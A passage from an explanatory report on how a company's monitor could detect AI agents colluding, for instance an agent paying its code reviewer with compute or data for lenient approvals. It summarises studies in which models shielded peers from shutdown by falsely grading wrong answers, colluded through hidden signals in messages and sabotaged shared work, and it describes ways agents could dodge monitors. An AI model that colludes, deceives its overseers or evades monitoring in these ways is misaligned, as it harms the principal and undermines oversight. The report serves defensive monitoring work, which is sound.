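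The monitor would detect the extra tokens much sooner. If A's token use typically varies by 20,000 from task to task, the monitor would need only about four tasks on each side, according to the corresponding formula for averages, which is rough for such small numbers. But A could hide the difference by wasting 40,000 tokens on each task it does for its other partners, at 40 cents per task. The monitor would then have to rely on success rates again.

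### Whether AI agents treat some partners better

Researchers do not yet seem to have tested whether an AI agent works harder for a partner that can do it a favour. In several experiments, however, models changed the quality of their work, their willingness to help or their judgments depending on who benefited.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 the same 50 coding tasks with different descriptions of the customer. The model wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt had no such description, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Each description had only 250 responses, and the Tibet example was one of 121 configurations, so chance could account for part of that rise. But CrowdStrike, a security company, reports statistically significant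 effects for several politically sensitive descriptions. It suspects an unintended effect of training, not a deliberate attempt to harm these customers. The design would suit a monitor because it keeps the task fixed and changes only who the work is for.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether agents would pay to help a partner. An agent could answer a question for its own reward or pay to find a hidden danger in its partner's case. Finding the danger benefited the agent only if its share of the team's reward exceeded 0.35 plus the cost of looking. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked when its share was just below this threshold and always looked when it was just above. Fable 5 looked in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so left it worse off. But in a version where the agents played the whole game themselves, Fable stopped looking as the cost rose. An agent like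 Sol might also look in return for a promised favour, but the experiment did not test this.

Past dealings can also affect generosity. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents into arbitrary groups and had them divide points for ten rounds. Each agent then chose how many of ten points to keep and how many to give to a member of each group. In 11 of 15 OpenAI models, the shared history increased the gap in favour of the agent's own group by about 3.5 to 8 points. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 models favoured the outsider. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism after the ten rounds, though Astra favoured its own group when Chen gave it a scripted history of groups favouring their own members. The results suggest that many models would treat a generous partner differently from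 a stingy one, although the study measured how agents gave away points, not how carefully they worked.

There is more direct evidence of lenient judging. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models acted to protect another model from shutdown, especially if it had cooperated with them before. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro marked a peer's wrong answers as correct, with invented technical justifications, to lift the peer's score above the shutdown threshold. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection was no stronger for AI peers than for humans with the same history. The leniency may therefore reflect past cooperation or a reluctance to cause serious harm, and it might not appear in an ordinary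 code review, where a low score harms the author much less.

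## Testing a record of exchanges for hidden payment

Once the monitor has valued each of A's gifts, it can compare their total value with the value of what B gave in return. The figures below come from the earlier examples, in the version where A's chips were idle. The tip is worth $20 because B could have run an equally accurate test for that price.

| Gift | Cost to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
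| 40 GPU-hours | $4.00 | $110 |
| Dataset | Almost nothing | $100 |
| Tip | Almost nothing | $20 |
| Careful work on one subtask | $0.40 | $24 |
| **Total** | **About $4.40** | **$254** |

B's script was valued at $6 in earlier examples. Suppose the monitor now finds that A uses the script regularly, which makes it worth between $20 and $60 to A.

### Why one exchange rarely settles the matter

As with the GPU-hours alone, the result depends on how the monitor values A's gifts. If it values them at A's cost, A gave up $4.40 for a script worth $20 to $60, which leaves nothing to explain. If it values them at their worth to B, A gave $254 for the same script, which leaves $194 to $234 unexplained. Both agents also gained from the exchange, so it lies within the fair range.

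Small changes in the facts can make the verdict uncertain even when the monitor values the bundle at its cost to A. If A had needed to move its urgent test to rented chips, the bundle would have cost it about $47. That is within the $20 to $60 range for the script, so the monitor could not tell whether A gained or lost.

The gifts may also overlap. If B learned from the tip which approach worked, B might have needed only half of the GPU-hours, and the gifts together would be worth $55 less than their separate values added up.

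A single exchange is strong evidence of hidden payment only if the giver lost by it on every reasonable estimate, so the monitor usually needs a longer record.

### Imbalance that persists between two agents

Honest partners often exchange goods on uneven terms because one has chips to spare and the other has a deadline. The monitor should therefore check whether the exchanges between A and B are more uneven than those of a *comparison pair*, meaning two agents that make similar exchanges but have no favour to buy from each other. A good comparison pair matches A with an agent that never reviews A's work, or B with an agent whose work B never reviews. Using both kinds helps the monitor tell whether A gives everyone generous terms or B needs them from everyone.

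For each exchange, the monitor can calculate

imbalance = value to B of what A gave − value to A of what B gave

Suppose A and B have made 12 exchanges with an average imbalance of $210. Eight comparison pairs have made 48 exchanges between them, with an average imbalance of $150 in favour of the agent with less to spare. Individual exchanges typically vary by $80 around these averages. The typical random error in the gap between the two averages is then

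$80 × √(1/12 + 1/48) ≈ $26

The gap of $60 is about 2.3 times this error, which would be unusual by chance alone. After a single exchange between A and B, the same gap would have been smaller than the typical error. A longer record can reveal smaller overpayments, up to a limit discussed in a later section.

Comparing pairs of agents also protects against some of the monitor's valuation errors. If the monitor overvalues compute by 50%, it does so for every pair, so the error cannot create a gap between pairs that exchange the same goods on the same terms. The error can create a gap if A gives B mostly compute while the comparison pairs mostly share data.

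However, this calculation assumes that all honest pairs are alike, but some agents work on related projects and have more to offer each other. If the averages of honest pairs typically differ by $40 for such reasons, the $60 gap is only about 1.2 times the typical error, and more exchanges between A and B would not help much. The monitor would learn more from the dates of the exchanges. If the gap opened when B began to review A's code and closed when another agent took over the reviews, it would be much harder to explain by related projects.

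A could try to defeat the comparison by being equally generous to everyone. It would have to give up a lot of compute to do this, but it could share a dataset with everyone and lose almost nothing. B would still benefit from the dataset, though it would have less reason to see it as a payment.

### Whether gifts predict approvals

A monitor can avoid prices altogether by testing whether B treats A's work more favourably after A has given it something. Suppose B has reviewed 120 of A's submissions, half of them within a week of a gift:

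| | Approved | Rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a week of a gift | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| At other times | 42 | 18 | 70% |

The usual test for a difference between two rates is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, *p* is the overall rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of submissions. Here the overall rate is 80%, so

z = 0.20 / 0.073 ≈ 2.7

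If gifts made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about six times in a thousand.

That figure assumes that B judges each submission separately. If A submits code in batches of four and B approves or rejects each batch as a whole, the 120 submissions contain only 30 separate decisions, and *z* falls to about 1.4. The monitor also has to choose the one-week window before looking at the results. If it tried several windows and reported only the most striking result, a large *z* would be much weaker evidence.

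B can also approve weak code first, trusting A to send a gift later. The monitor can check whether A's gifts become more common after B approves code that another reviewer would have rejected.

Neither version of the test would detect a deal in which B always approves A's code, because B's leniency would not vary with A's gifts. To find such a deal, the monitor would have to compare B's approval rate for A's code with other reviewers' rate for A's code and with B's rate for other agents' code.

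### The innocent explanation and a second review

A's code may be better around the time of a gift. A might receive something useful in return, such as B's script, and make fewer mistakes. The two agents may discuss the code while arranging the exchange, so A learns what B looks for. Or quiet weeks could explain both the gifts and the better code, because A then has idle chips and more time to check its work.

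The remedy is an independent second review. The monitor gives the same 120 submissions to agent C, which has no dealings with A and does not know which submissions followed a gift. The results might look like either of these:

| | After a gift | At other times | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's approvals | 54 of 60 | 42 of 60 | 20 points |
| C's approvals if the code was better | 48 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 20 points |
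| C's approvals if B was lenient | 37 of 60 | 37 of 60 | None |

C is stricter than B in both cases, but that does not matter because the monitor compares how much each reviewer's approval rate changes after a gift.

Real results would seldom be this clear. With 60 submissions in each group, the typical random error in C's difference is about nine points, so a difference of ten points would be consistent with either explanation. The monitor can learn more from the same reviews by looking at individual disagreements. If B approved many submissions that C rejected, and most of those submissions followed gifts, a person can read them and decide who was right.

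C also needs to be able to catch faults that B might miss. If both agents run on the same model, they may overlook the same mistakes, and C's approvals would then make B's look more reasonable than they were.

A confirmed pattern of leniency would still not prove that B had made a deal with A. B might have come to favour A without any agreement, as the experiments on favouritism suggest some models would. The company has a reason to change its reviewer either way.

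### Measuring the principal's loss directly

A monitor could also start by estimating the harm, meaning how much worse the principal's results are than if the agents had worked only for the principal. This difference is called *regret*. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces simulated workplaces in which researchers can calculate it.

In one of these workplaces, agents act for software engineers who share a list of tasks. The agents discuss the list over several rounds, then each claims a task or skips. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tasks claimed, and falls when an agent takes a task that suits it badly or two agents claim the same one. In another workplace, hospital departments schedule patients while an agent called the provisioner moves supplies between hospitals. In a third, agents arrange meetings.

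Because the score is an explicit formula, the researchers can compare the team's result with a reference:

regret = best score − actual score

They also calculate a regret for each agent, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The *coalition advantage* is then

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected partners

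For example, if two suspected partners could each have gained 1 more by choosing differently and the other agents could each have gained 3 more, the coalition advantage is 3 − 1 = 2, which means the partners ended up closer to their best available outcome than the others did. Separately, a language model reads the messages and scores them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and did not suggest that they collude. They ran 19 models, using the same ten random starting points with and without the channel. The private channel raised the average score for suspicious messages by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not detect a gain for the partners. Eleven of the 19 models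 showed some increase in advantage, close to the number expected by chance.

The agents' messages therefore became more collusive, but the agents did not reliably collude. A monitor that relied on messages alone would have raised many alarms about plans that never led to collusion. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another place to talk.

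They then ran GPT-4.1-mini from 50 starting points, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They treat this finding as exploratory because they had picked the model for its high earlier result.

In the hospital experiments, some agents were instructed to help their coalition without visibly harming the hospitals. When the coalition included the provisioner, it came close to its own best outcome, while overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same level as in teams with no coalition. Regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 when such coalitions tried to damage the result, even though this also hurt the coalitions themselves. A monitor that tracked only overall regret would therefore have detected the sabotage but not the coalitions that quietly benefited themselves.

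One persuasion tactic in the study resembles a trade in favours. A colluding agent presents its choice as a kindness to another agent and asks for something in return. The results were mixed, and each condition had only five runs. For GPT-4o-mini, the tactic roughly halved the coalition's regret when all messages went through one central agent, but more than doubled it when every agent could talk to every other. In the worse cases, the partners pursued the same attractive task and interfered with each other.

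Nakamura and colleagues also tested a monitor that read the private channel and announced any secret coordination to the whole group. In 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, the coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. This is encouraging for monitors that can read every message, but such a monitor would not help against A's gift of spare GPU-hours if B understood it without any discussion.

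Regret is harder to measure in a real company, which has no formula for its best possible result and does not know in advance which agents to suspect. For code review, the monitor could roughly estimate it from C's second reviews. B's approval rate rose by 20 points after gifts, which is 12 extra approvals out of 60. If C's reviews show that those 12 should have been rejections, and each one costs the company $250 in repairs, the loss is $3,000. That is far more than the gifts cost A, so a monitor should not dismiss a pattern of gifts because they are cheap.

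### How cartels paid their members through ordinary trade

Price-fixing cartels, groups of competing companies that agree to keep prices high, have had good reason to disguise payments as trade. Each member is tempted to sell more than its share at the high price, so many cartels set sales quotas and make members that exceed them compensate the rest.

In the early 1990s, five companies fixed the price of lysine, an additive for animal feed. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, give the quotas they agreed for worldwide sales in 1992:

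| Company | Quota (tons) |
|---|---|
| Ajinomoto | 73,500 |
| Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) | 48,000 |
| Kyowa | 37,000 |
| Sewon | 20,500 |
| Cheil | 6,000 |

Each company reported its sales to an Ajinomoto executive, who drew up monthly scorecards. Under the cartel's rules, a company that had sold too much had to buy lysine from companies that had sold too little. In *The Fly On The Wall Has Been Bugged*, Hammond (2001), who ran criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, called this scheme typical of international cartels. The FBI had secretly filmed the lysine executives' meetings.

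Buying goods at the going price can be a hidden payment. Suppose a company in a lysine cartel has sold 1,000 tons more than the members agreed, and lysine costs $1,500 a ton to make. The cartel price is $2,300 a ton, close to the $1.05 a pound that the members agreed to charge by the end of September 1992. The company buys 1,000 tons from a partner for $2.3 million. If it has spare capacity, it could have made the same lysine for $1.5 million, so it loses $800,000 and its partner gains $800,000. This has the same effect as handing over $800,000 in cash, but the invoice shows an ordinary purchase at the market price.

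The market price hides the payment because it is the wrong measure of value to the buyer. The replacement cost for a company with idle machines is only $1,500 a ton, so $2,300 is outside the fair range. If its factory were already running at full capacity, $2,300 could be fair.

Some cartel members paid their partners by selling to them cheaply. In *Balancing the Conspiracy's Books*, Leslie (2018) describes vitamin producers that had exceeded their quotas and sold vitamins at cost to partners that had fallen short. The partners resold them at the cartel price and kept the profit.

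Cartels that operated openly and legally had less need to disguise their payments. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country that exceeded its quota paid $4 into a common fund for each extra ton, and a country that fell short received $2 for each missing ton. Later cartels had to avoid leaving a trail of unexplained payments, which fits Tirole's view that hidden transfers usually take forms other than money.

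The members also had to monitor each other, with mixed success. Cheil said it had given its partners misleading sales figures, and Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. In a similar cartel for citric acid, the members decided in 1991 that the German company Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from ADM. Haarmann & Reimer was unhappy, but according to Leslie, an executive from another member warned that refusing would destroy the trust the cartel depended on. Harrington and Skrzypacz show mathematically that members can have good reason to report honestly under such a scheme if total demand does not vary too much.

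### When trade between rivals is evidence

American courts rarely see direct proof of price fixing. A plaintiff usually has to show that companies raised prices together, and then produce further evidence, called *plus factors*, that they did so by agreement. Leslie argues that sales between competitors should always count as a plus factor, and that some circumstances make them much stronger evidence. Most of these have a counterpart among AI agents:

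| Sales between rivals are more suspicious when | Possible counterpart for A and B |
|---|---|
| The buyer has stock or spare capacity | B gives A something valuable for GPU-hours while its own chips are idle |
| The companies have been reporting their sales to each other | The agents keep a shared tally of gifts and approvals |
| Market shares stay stable | Gifts keep restoring the same balance between gifts and approvals |
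| The price is far from the market price | The return lies outside the fair range |
| Nobody can give an innocent reason | The stated purpose conflicts with other records |

Leslie quotes a more specific sign proposed by the economist Joseph Harrington. One company sells more than its historical share, another sells less, and the first then buys a large amount from the second. A monitor could similarly look for gifts that follow an unusually valuable favour.

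In a 2002 case about high-fructose corn syrup, Judge Richard Posner saw nothing suspicious in a company occasionally buying from a competitor to supply a customer it could not supply itself, since the company would rather do that than send the customer to a rival. But he thought it was suspicious that the corn syrup makers bought from each other when they could have made the product themselves for less. His court sent the case back to the lower court, and the defendants later settled for hundreds of millions of dollars.

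In *Valspar v. DuPont* (2017), a divided appeals court reached a different result about manufacturers of the pigment titanium dioxide, who had announced 31 parallel price increases and sold pigment to each other. The majority agreed with the lower court that the sales were "just as consistent with non-collusive activity as with conspiracy." It found that they were too small to shift market shares much, and accepted that Hurricane Katrina had damaged one of DuPont's plants and that some of the sales came under an agreement to share patents.

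Leslie, a critic of the decision, replies that a cartel uses such sales to make small corrections. The citric acid cartel set market shares to within a tenth of a percentage point, and Haarmann & Reimer's compensation to its rivals never exceeded 2% of its worldwide sales. He adds that the hurricane explains why DuPont wanted to buy pigment, but not why its competitors would sell it cheaply instead of trying to win DuPont's customers. The dissenting judge noted that one competitor, Kronos, paid DuPont on average 16% less than DuPont's own customers did. Leslie argues that a jury should have decided whether the innocent explanations were true, whereas the court asked only whether they were reasonable.

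His point about small sales applies to A and B, whose individual gifts might look too small to investigate. But most of his examples come from known cartels. They show that cartel members often trade with each other, but provide much less evidence of how often honest competitors do. The corn syrup case is a partial exception, because the plaintiffs offered evidence that the companies traded with each other more during the alleged conspiracy. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how strongly trade between competitors points to collusion. The problem is worse for AI agents, because they readily help each other for no reward.

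### When a better negotiator looks like a bribe-taker

A persistent imbalance can also arise because one agent bargains better than the other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents listed items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees. In the run that counted, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

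Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model than Opus. Using 161 items that sold in more than one version, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller did, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

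The employees did not notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06, so asking them whether a trade seemed fair would not have revealed the price gaps. A monitor could not have predicted the gaps from the employees' instructions either, because telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices.

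No agent in the experiment had a favour to sell. But if an Opus agent and a Haiku agent traded 100 times, a gap of $2.68 per item would add up to $268, always in the same direction, and a monitor could mistake this for hidden payment. More data would make that false alarm more likely, because the gap is real even though its cause is innocent. The monitor should therefore choose comparison pairs that use the same models in the same roles.

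The direction of the imbalance also matters. A difference in bargaining skill should favor the stronger model. If A is the stronger model but keeps giving B more than it gets back, that difference makes the pattern harder to explain.

Other odd transfers in Project Deal can be explained only by the owners' instructions to their agents. One agent offered a free day with its owner's dog because the owner wanted to arrange an experience, not sell anything. Another bought itself 19 ping-pong balls because its owner had told it to choose a gift. A monitor needs to see such instructions before it can call a transfer unexplained.

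### How many alarms would be true

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 pairs of agents and 2% of them collude. The monitor's test catches 80% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It will then flag

- 16 of the 20 colluding pairs
- 49 of the 980 honest pairs.

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about a quarter, are correct. In general,

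share of alarms that are correct = bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

where *b* is the share of pairs that collude (the *base rate*), *s* is the share of colluding pairs that the test catches, and *f* is the share of honest pairs that it flags.

| Share of pairs that collude | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 20% | 80% |

The 2% is an assumption, since no one has measured how often AI agents pay each other for favours. The monitor might know that it is too low or too high for particular pairs. An agent and its reviewer, such as A and B, have more to gain from a deal than two agents who never deal with each other's work, so the same alarm deserves more weight for them.

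The monitor can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a pair. If it flagged only 1% of honest pairs, a typical test of this kind would catch about 56% of colluding pairs instead of 80%. Just over half of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss nine of the 20 colluding pairs.

Running a second, different test on the 65 flagged pairs works better. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it will flag about 13 of the 16 colluding pairs and two or three of the 49 honest ones, so about 84% of the pairs it flags will be colluding.

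However, the errors of two tests are often related. If A and B work on similar projects, they will have more to give each other, so their exchanges will be larger and perhaps more uneven. B will also understand A's code better and may approve it more readily. Both the imbalance test and the approval test would then flag an honest pair because their projects are similar. A blind second review is a more useful follow-up because the reviewer judges the code itself.

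The monitor's response to an alarm should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a second review costs $100 per pair, checking all 65 pairs would cost $6,500. If each colluding pair costs the company $3,000, as in the earlier estimate, the 16 colluding pairs would cost $48,000. The reviews are worth the money even though three-quarters of them will find nothing wrong. Splitting up all 65 pairs without checking would be much harder to justify, because it would also end 49 honest working relationships.

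## Ways to reveal values, and rules that need no valuation

The tests in the last section rely on the monitor's estimates of value, but A and B know more than the monitor about what their gifts are worth. Asking them is little help, because they can understate a gift's value without penalty. Economists have designed ways of asking that leave agents worse off if they answer falsely. A principal can also change the rules so that agents have fewer ways to pay each other, which makes the value of any one gift less important.

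### Bidding against a random price

To find out what A's dataset is worth to B, the monitor can ask B for the most it would pay, then draw a price at random. If the price is no higher than B's bid, B pays that price and gets the dataset. Otherwise B pays nothing and doesn't get it. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed this method in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964).

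B's bid determines whether it buys, but not how much it pays. If the dataset is worth $100 to B and it bids $60, it misses out whenever the price falls between $60 and $100, when it would have gained by buying. If it bids $140, it may have to pay more than the dataset is worth. When every price from $0 to $200 is equally likely, B's expected gain is

(v × b − b²/2) / 200

where *v* is the value to B and *b* is its bid. An honest bid of $100 gives an expected gain of $25, while bids of $60 and $140 each give $21. The monitor can also ask A for the lowest price it would accept, which reveals the giver's cost. The two answers mark the ends of the fair range.

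The method also helps with information, because B can bid for a tip before reading it, when the tip hasn't yet changed B's confidence. If B is 60% sure of the right approach, it should bid $30 for A's tip, the value calculated earlier.

This method works only if B pays with something it cares about, such as part of its compute budget, and has no other reason to mislead the monitor. In the example, bidding $60 costs B only $4 on average, so B gains by bidding low if that protects a corrupt bargain worth more than $4. The monitor can make the lie more expensive by drawing prices from a narrower range around the likely value. With prices between $50 and $150, the same bid costs B $8 on average.

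Honest bidders also make mistakes. Cason and Plott, in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, used the method to measure the value of a card that people could exchange for $2. The method failed to recover the card's $2 value because some people misunderstood the task.

Language models make similar mistakes. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four models in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is best in these auctions for the same reason it is best with a random price. The item was worth between $0 and $49 to each bidder, and all four models underbid on average, by between $0.50 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and $5.30 (Gemma 3 27B). If agents generally underbid like this, the monitor will undervalue gifts, and averaging over more bids will not correct the error.

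The models did better when the price rose in steps and they only had to decide whether to stay in, with the largest average error falling to $1.20. A monitor could adapt this by choosing a random price in secret and asking B at each step whether it would still buy. Setting out the possible outcomes of a bid also roughly halved the errors, but prompting the models to think about the other bidders made them play worse overall. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes, and more capable models already bid almost honestly.

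A bidder may also not know what a good is worth to it. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) shows that bids against a random price can give a poor estimate of value when bidders have to gather information to learn their own values. B might guess the value of A's dataset because a better bid wouldn't gain B enough to justify testing the data.

### What agents bid for a partner's log

*Sticky Collusion* used a random price to measure how much language-model agents valued evidence. Two agents each check a short program, exchange messages about their work, and accept or reject each other's work. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict is right and another 10 if its partner's verdict is right. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after reading its partner's complete log, but logs are at least 2,000 characters long and messages are limited to 200. Agents with no shared history reject each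 other's work, as the rules require. After some rounds with rewards, many pairs begin to accept each other's summaries instead, which the study counts as collusion.

In one test, agents running on GPT-6-Luna could bid up to 30 points for the complete log:

| Agents | Average bid | Bids of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh agents with no memory of earlier rounds | 10.8 | 0 of 60 |
| Agents saved before they began to collude | 6.8 | 18 of 60 |
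| Colluding agents | 7.2 | 17 of 60 |

The study attributes the drop in bids to experience of playing for rewards, because the agents saved before colluding bid just as little. A reader who compared only the first and last rows might conclude instead that collusion made agents care less about evidence. A monitor that compared A and B only with newly started agents could make the same mistake, so it should compare them with their own earlier behaviour where it can.

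The fresh agents' average is also suspiciously high, because the log can help an agent only with its own verdict, and a correct verdict earns 10 points. The fresh agents may have bid too much, or they may have placed some value on following the rules.

### Declared values and the right to buy

Importers who paid duty as a percentage of the value they declared had a reason to declare too little. To discourage this, the 1860 trade treaty between Britain and France let customs officers buy goods at the declared value plus 5% if they thought that value was too low.

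Suppose goods are worth $1,000 and the duty is 10%. An importer that declares $600 saves $40 if the officers let the goods through. If they buy the goods for $630 and charge no duty, the importer ends up $270 worse off than if it had declared the true value and paid the $100 duty. Lying therefore pays only if the officers buy fewer than about 13% of such shipments. The duty also discourages importers from overstating values to protect themselves from such purchases.

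A company could apply the same rule to idle compute. Before lending B its 40 GPU-hours, A would declare how much it valued them, pay a small charge based on that figure, and sell them to any agent that offered the declared price. If A honestly declared $4, agent C could buy the hours at that price and A would lose nothing by the sale. But if A expected $90 worth of lenient reviews from B, it would have to declare about $94 to avoid a loss if C bought the hours. The monitor could then ask why A valued idle chips so highly. The rule fails if A has plenty of idle chips, because A can sell 40 hours to C and still lend 40 to B.

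The rule also fails for goods that A can copy. If C buys A's dataset, A can still give B a copy, so A risks nothing by declaring a value of zero. The company could require A to hand over the only copy, but A could then no longer use the data, and the company couldn't easily check that A had deleted every other copy.

Effort causes a different problem. C could pay A's declared price of 40 cents for A to take extra care for B, and A could use the tokens without taking any more care. C would need dozens of tasks to show that A hadn't provided what C paid for.

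### Offering other agents the same terms

The company could also require A to offer the same good to other agents before giving it to B. Suppose C offers the same script that B does, plus 24 compute credits. If A still chooses B, it has given up 24 credits to deal with its reviewer. The monitor can see this without valuing either the script or the GPU-hours.

A can supply a dataset to everyone, so it does not have to choose who gets it. If A refuses C a free copy on the terms it gave B, A needs to explain why, for example because it competes closely with C. The rule is much less useful for a tip about B's problem or extra care on B's subtask, because there may be no other agent that wants them. The rule also delays urgent help while other agents decide whether to make an offer.

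Competing offers are informative only if the agents really compete. If A auctioned its hours, B could promise C something for staying out. Goldberg and Hartline, in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, found that when bidders can make side payments, essentially the only sales that resist collusion are those with a take-it-or-leave-it price set in advance. B then has no reason to give C anything, because C's bid cannot change B's price. A random price has the same advantage. But neither method stops B from lying to protect a bargain outside the sale.

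### Hiding or replacing the partner

A monitor can learn more about A and B by changing one feature of their dealings and observing the effect. For example, it could remove A's name from a randomly chosen half of A's submissions before B reviews them. If B approves 90% of the named submissions and 70% of the others, A's name probably made the difference. An improvement in A's code after a gift could not explain the gap, because the monitor chose at random which submissions kept the name. About 60 submissions of each kind would usually be enough to detect a gap of this size, by the formula in the section on careful work.

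Similarly, the monitor could send B's subtasks to A under another agent's name and see whether A still takes extra care. Finding no difference would not clear either agent, because A may still recognise B's project and B may still recognise A's style. A difference can also be innocent, since B may have learned that A's code is reliable, so the monitor should check whether the extra approvals let more faults through.

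Another option is to give B's job to an outsider. The closest match is a fresh copy of the same model with the same public information but none of B's memories or private instructions. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) used this idea to look for private signals between sellers in a simulated market. In some markets, two sellers shared a convention for hiding price instructions in the wording of ordinary-looking messages. The test rewords a message without changing its meaning and compares how much the partner's and the outsider's decisions change, because only the partner should react to a hidden instruction.

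Each kind of market ran ten times. A gap of 0 means the partner and the outsider reacted equally, and the largest possible gap is 1.

| Market | Gap between partner and outsider | Markets flagged by a model that read every seller's messages |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated plans | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
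| Private convention | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| Private convention and openly stated plans | 0.48 to 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

The substitution test identified the markets with a private convention. The model that read the messages flagged honest markets more often than markets where the sellers used only the convention, because honest sellers talked openly about price floors.

The test detects private signals, but agents can collude without them. It missed the two sellers who colluded because they shared a reward, and it would miss a gift of GPU-hours that B understood without any coded message. Denamganaï instructed the partner to follow the convention and scripted the other seller's messages, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would invent such signals, or that the test would catch agents that expected to be tested.

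The principle is easier to apply to code review than the test itself. A fresh copy of B should be about as strict as B and overlook much the same faults. If B approves more of A's code than the copy does, the cause is probably something in B's memory or instructions. That could be a corrupt bargain or useful knowledge of A's project, and a person would still have to read the disputed code to find out which. If training made the model favour agents like A, both B and the copy would be lenient, and the comparison would not reveal the bias.

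### Pools, brokers and internal prices

A company can avoid valuing individual gifts by controlling who receives them. Under a *shared pool*, A returns idle chips to the scheduler, which assigns them to the most valuable waiting job. B may still get the chip time, but it has little reason to treat it as a favor from A. Agents can share datasets the same way, through a common library.

However, A may know things that the scheduler doesn't, such as that B's experiment is nearly finished, so the company loses some help that only A would have known to give. A also has less reason to free up chips or tidy a dataset if it gets nothing in return. Pools don't cover tips or careful work, and A could still steer compute to B by releasing chips when B's job is next in the queue.

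A *broker* lets agents trade voluntarily without learning each other's identity. A offers its 40 hours, and the broker finds a taker. This works well for standard goods such as compute but badly for advice, because B has to describe its problem and may need to ask A questions. Much of the informal help between agents who know each other's work would disappear.

The company could also give agents an internal currency and fix the prices. At the market price of $2.74 an hour, B would pay 110 credits for A's GPU-hours, and A could not offer a discount. The monitor would then only have to check that B transferred the credits, but the company would have to choose a good price.

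Suppose each hour would improve B's research by $1.50. At $2.74, B won't buy, so hours that would cost only 10 cents each in electricity go to waste. The company loses

40 × ($1.50 − $0.10) = $56

If the company sets the price at 10 cents instead, more agents may want the hours than A can supply. A can then choose who gets them, and use that favour as payment. A price close to the shadow price would reduce both problems, and a broker could choose among the remaining buyers at random.

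*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses separate currencies for AI agents as a way to keep a crash in fast-moving agent markets from spreading to the human economy. A separate currency that buys only a few things could also limit bribery, because it is less attractive as a bribe, but it is also less useful for honest trade.

### Caps and separate suppliers

A *cap* limits how much one agent may give another, for example to 10 GPU-hours a month. The monitor only has to count hours, and the cap limits the size of a bribe even if the monitor never detects one. If A's chips are idle and B could have rented the same hours, each hour A lends creates $2.64 in value, so a 10-hour cap would block 30 of A's 40 hours and cost the company about $79.

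A can evade a cap on each pair by lending hours to a third agent, which then lends them to B. The monitor can prevent this by capping everything B receives, but this blocks more of the honest help. Caps also limit data and advice poorly, because a single file or sentence may be worth more to B than all the GPU-hours.

The company could instead forbid agents to accept anything from an agent whose work they review. This blocks far fewer exchanges than a general ban. With 20 agents and two reviewers for each, the rule affects at most 40 of the 190 pairs. But reviewers often work on projects related to the code they review, so the blocked pairs may be the ones with the most to share.

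A could still help B before or after B is its reviewer. The company can make this harder by choosing each reviewer at random after A submits its code. If there are ten possible reviewers, A has to win over all ten to be sure of a lenient review. Giving all ten compute would take ten times as much as giving it to one, but sending them all the same data would take hardly any more effort.

### Why collusion can outlast rotation

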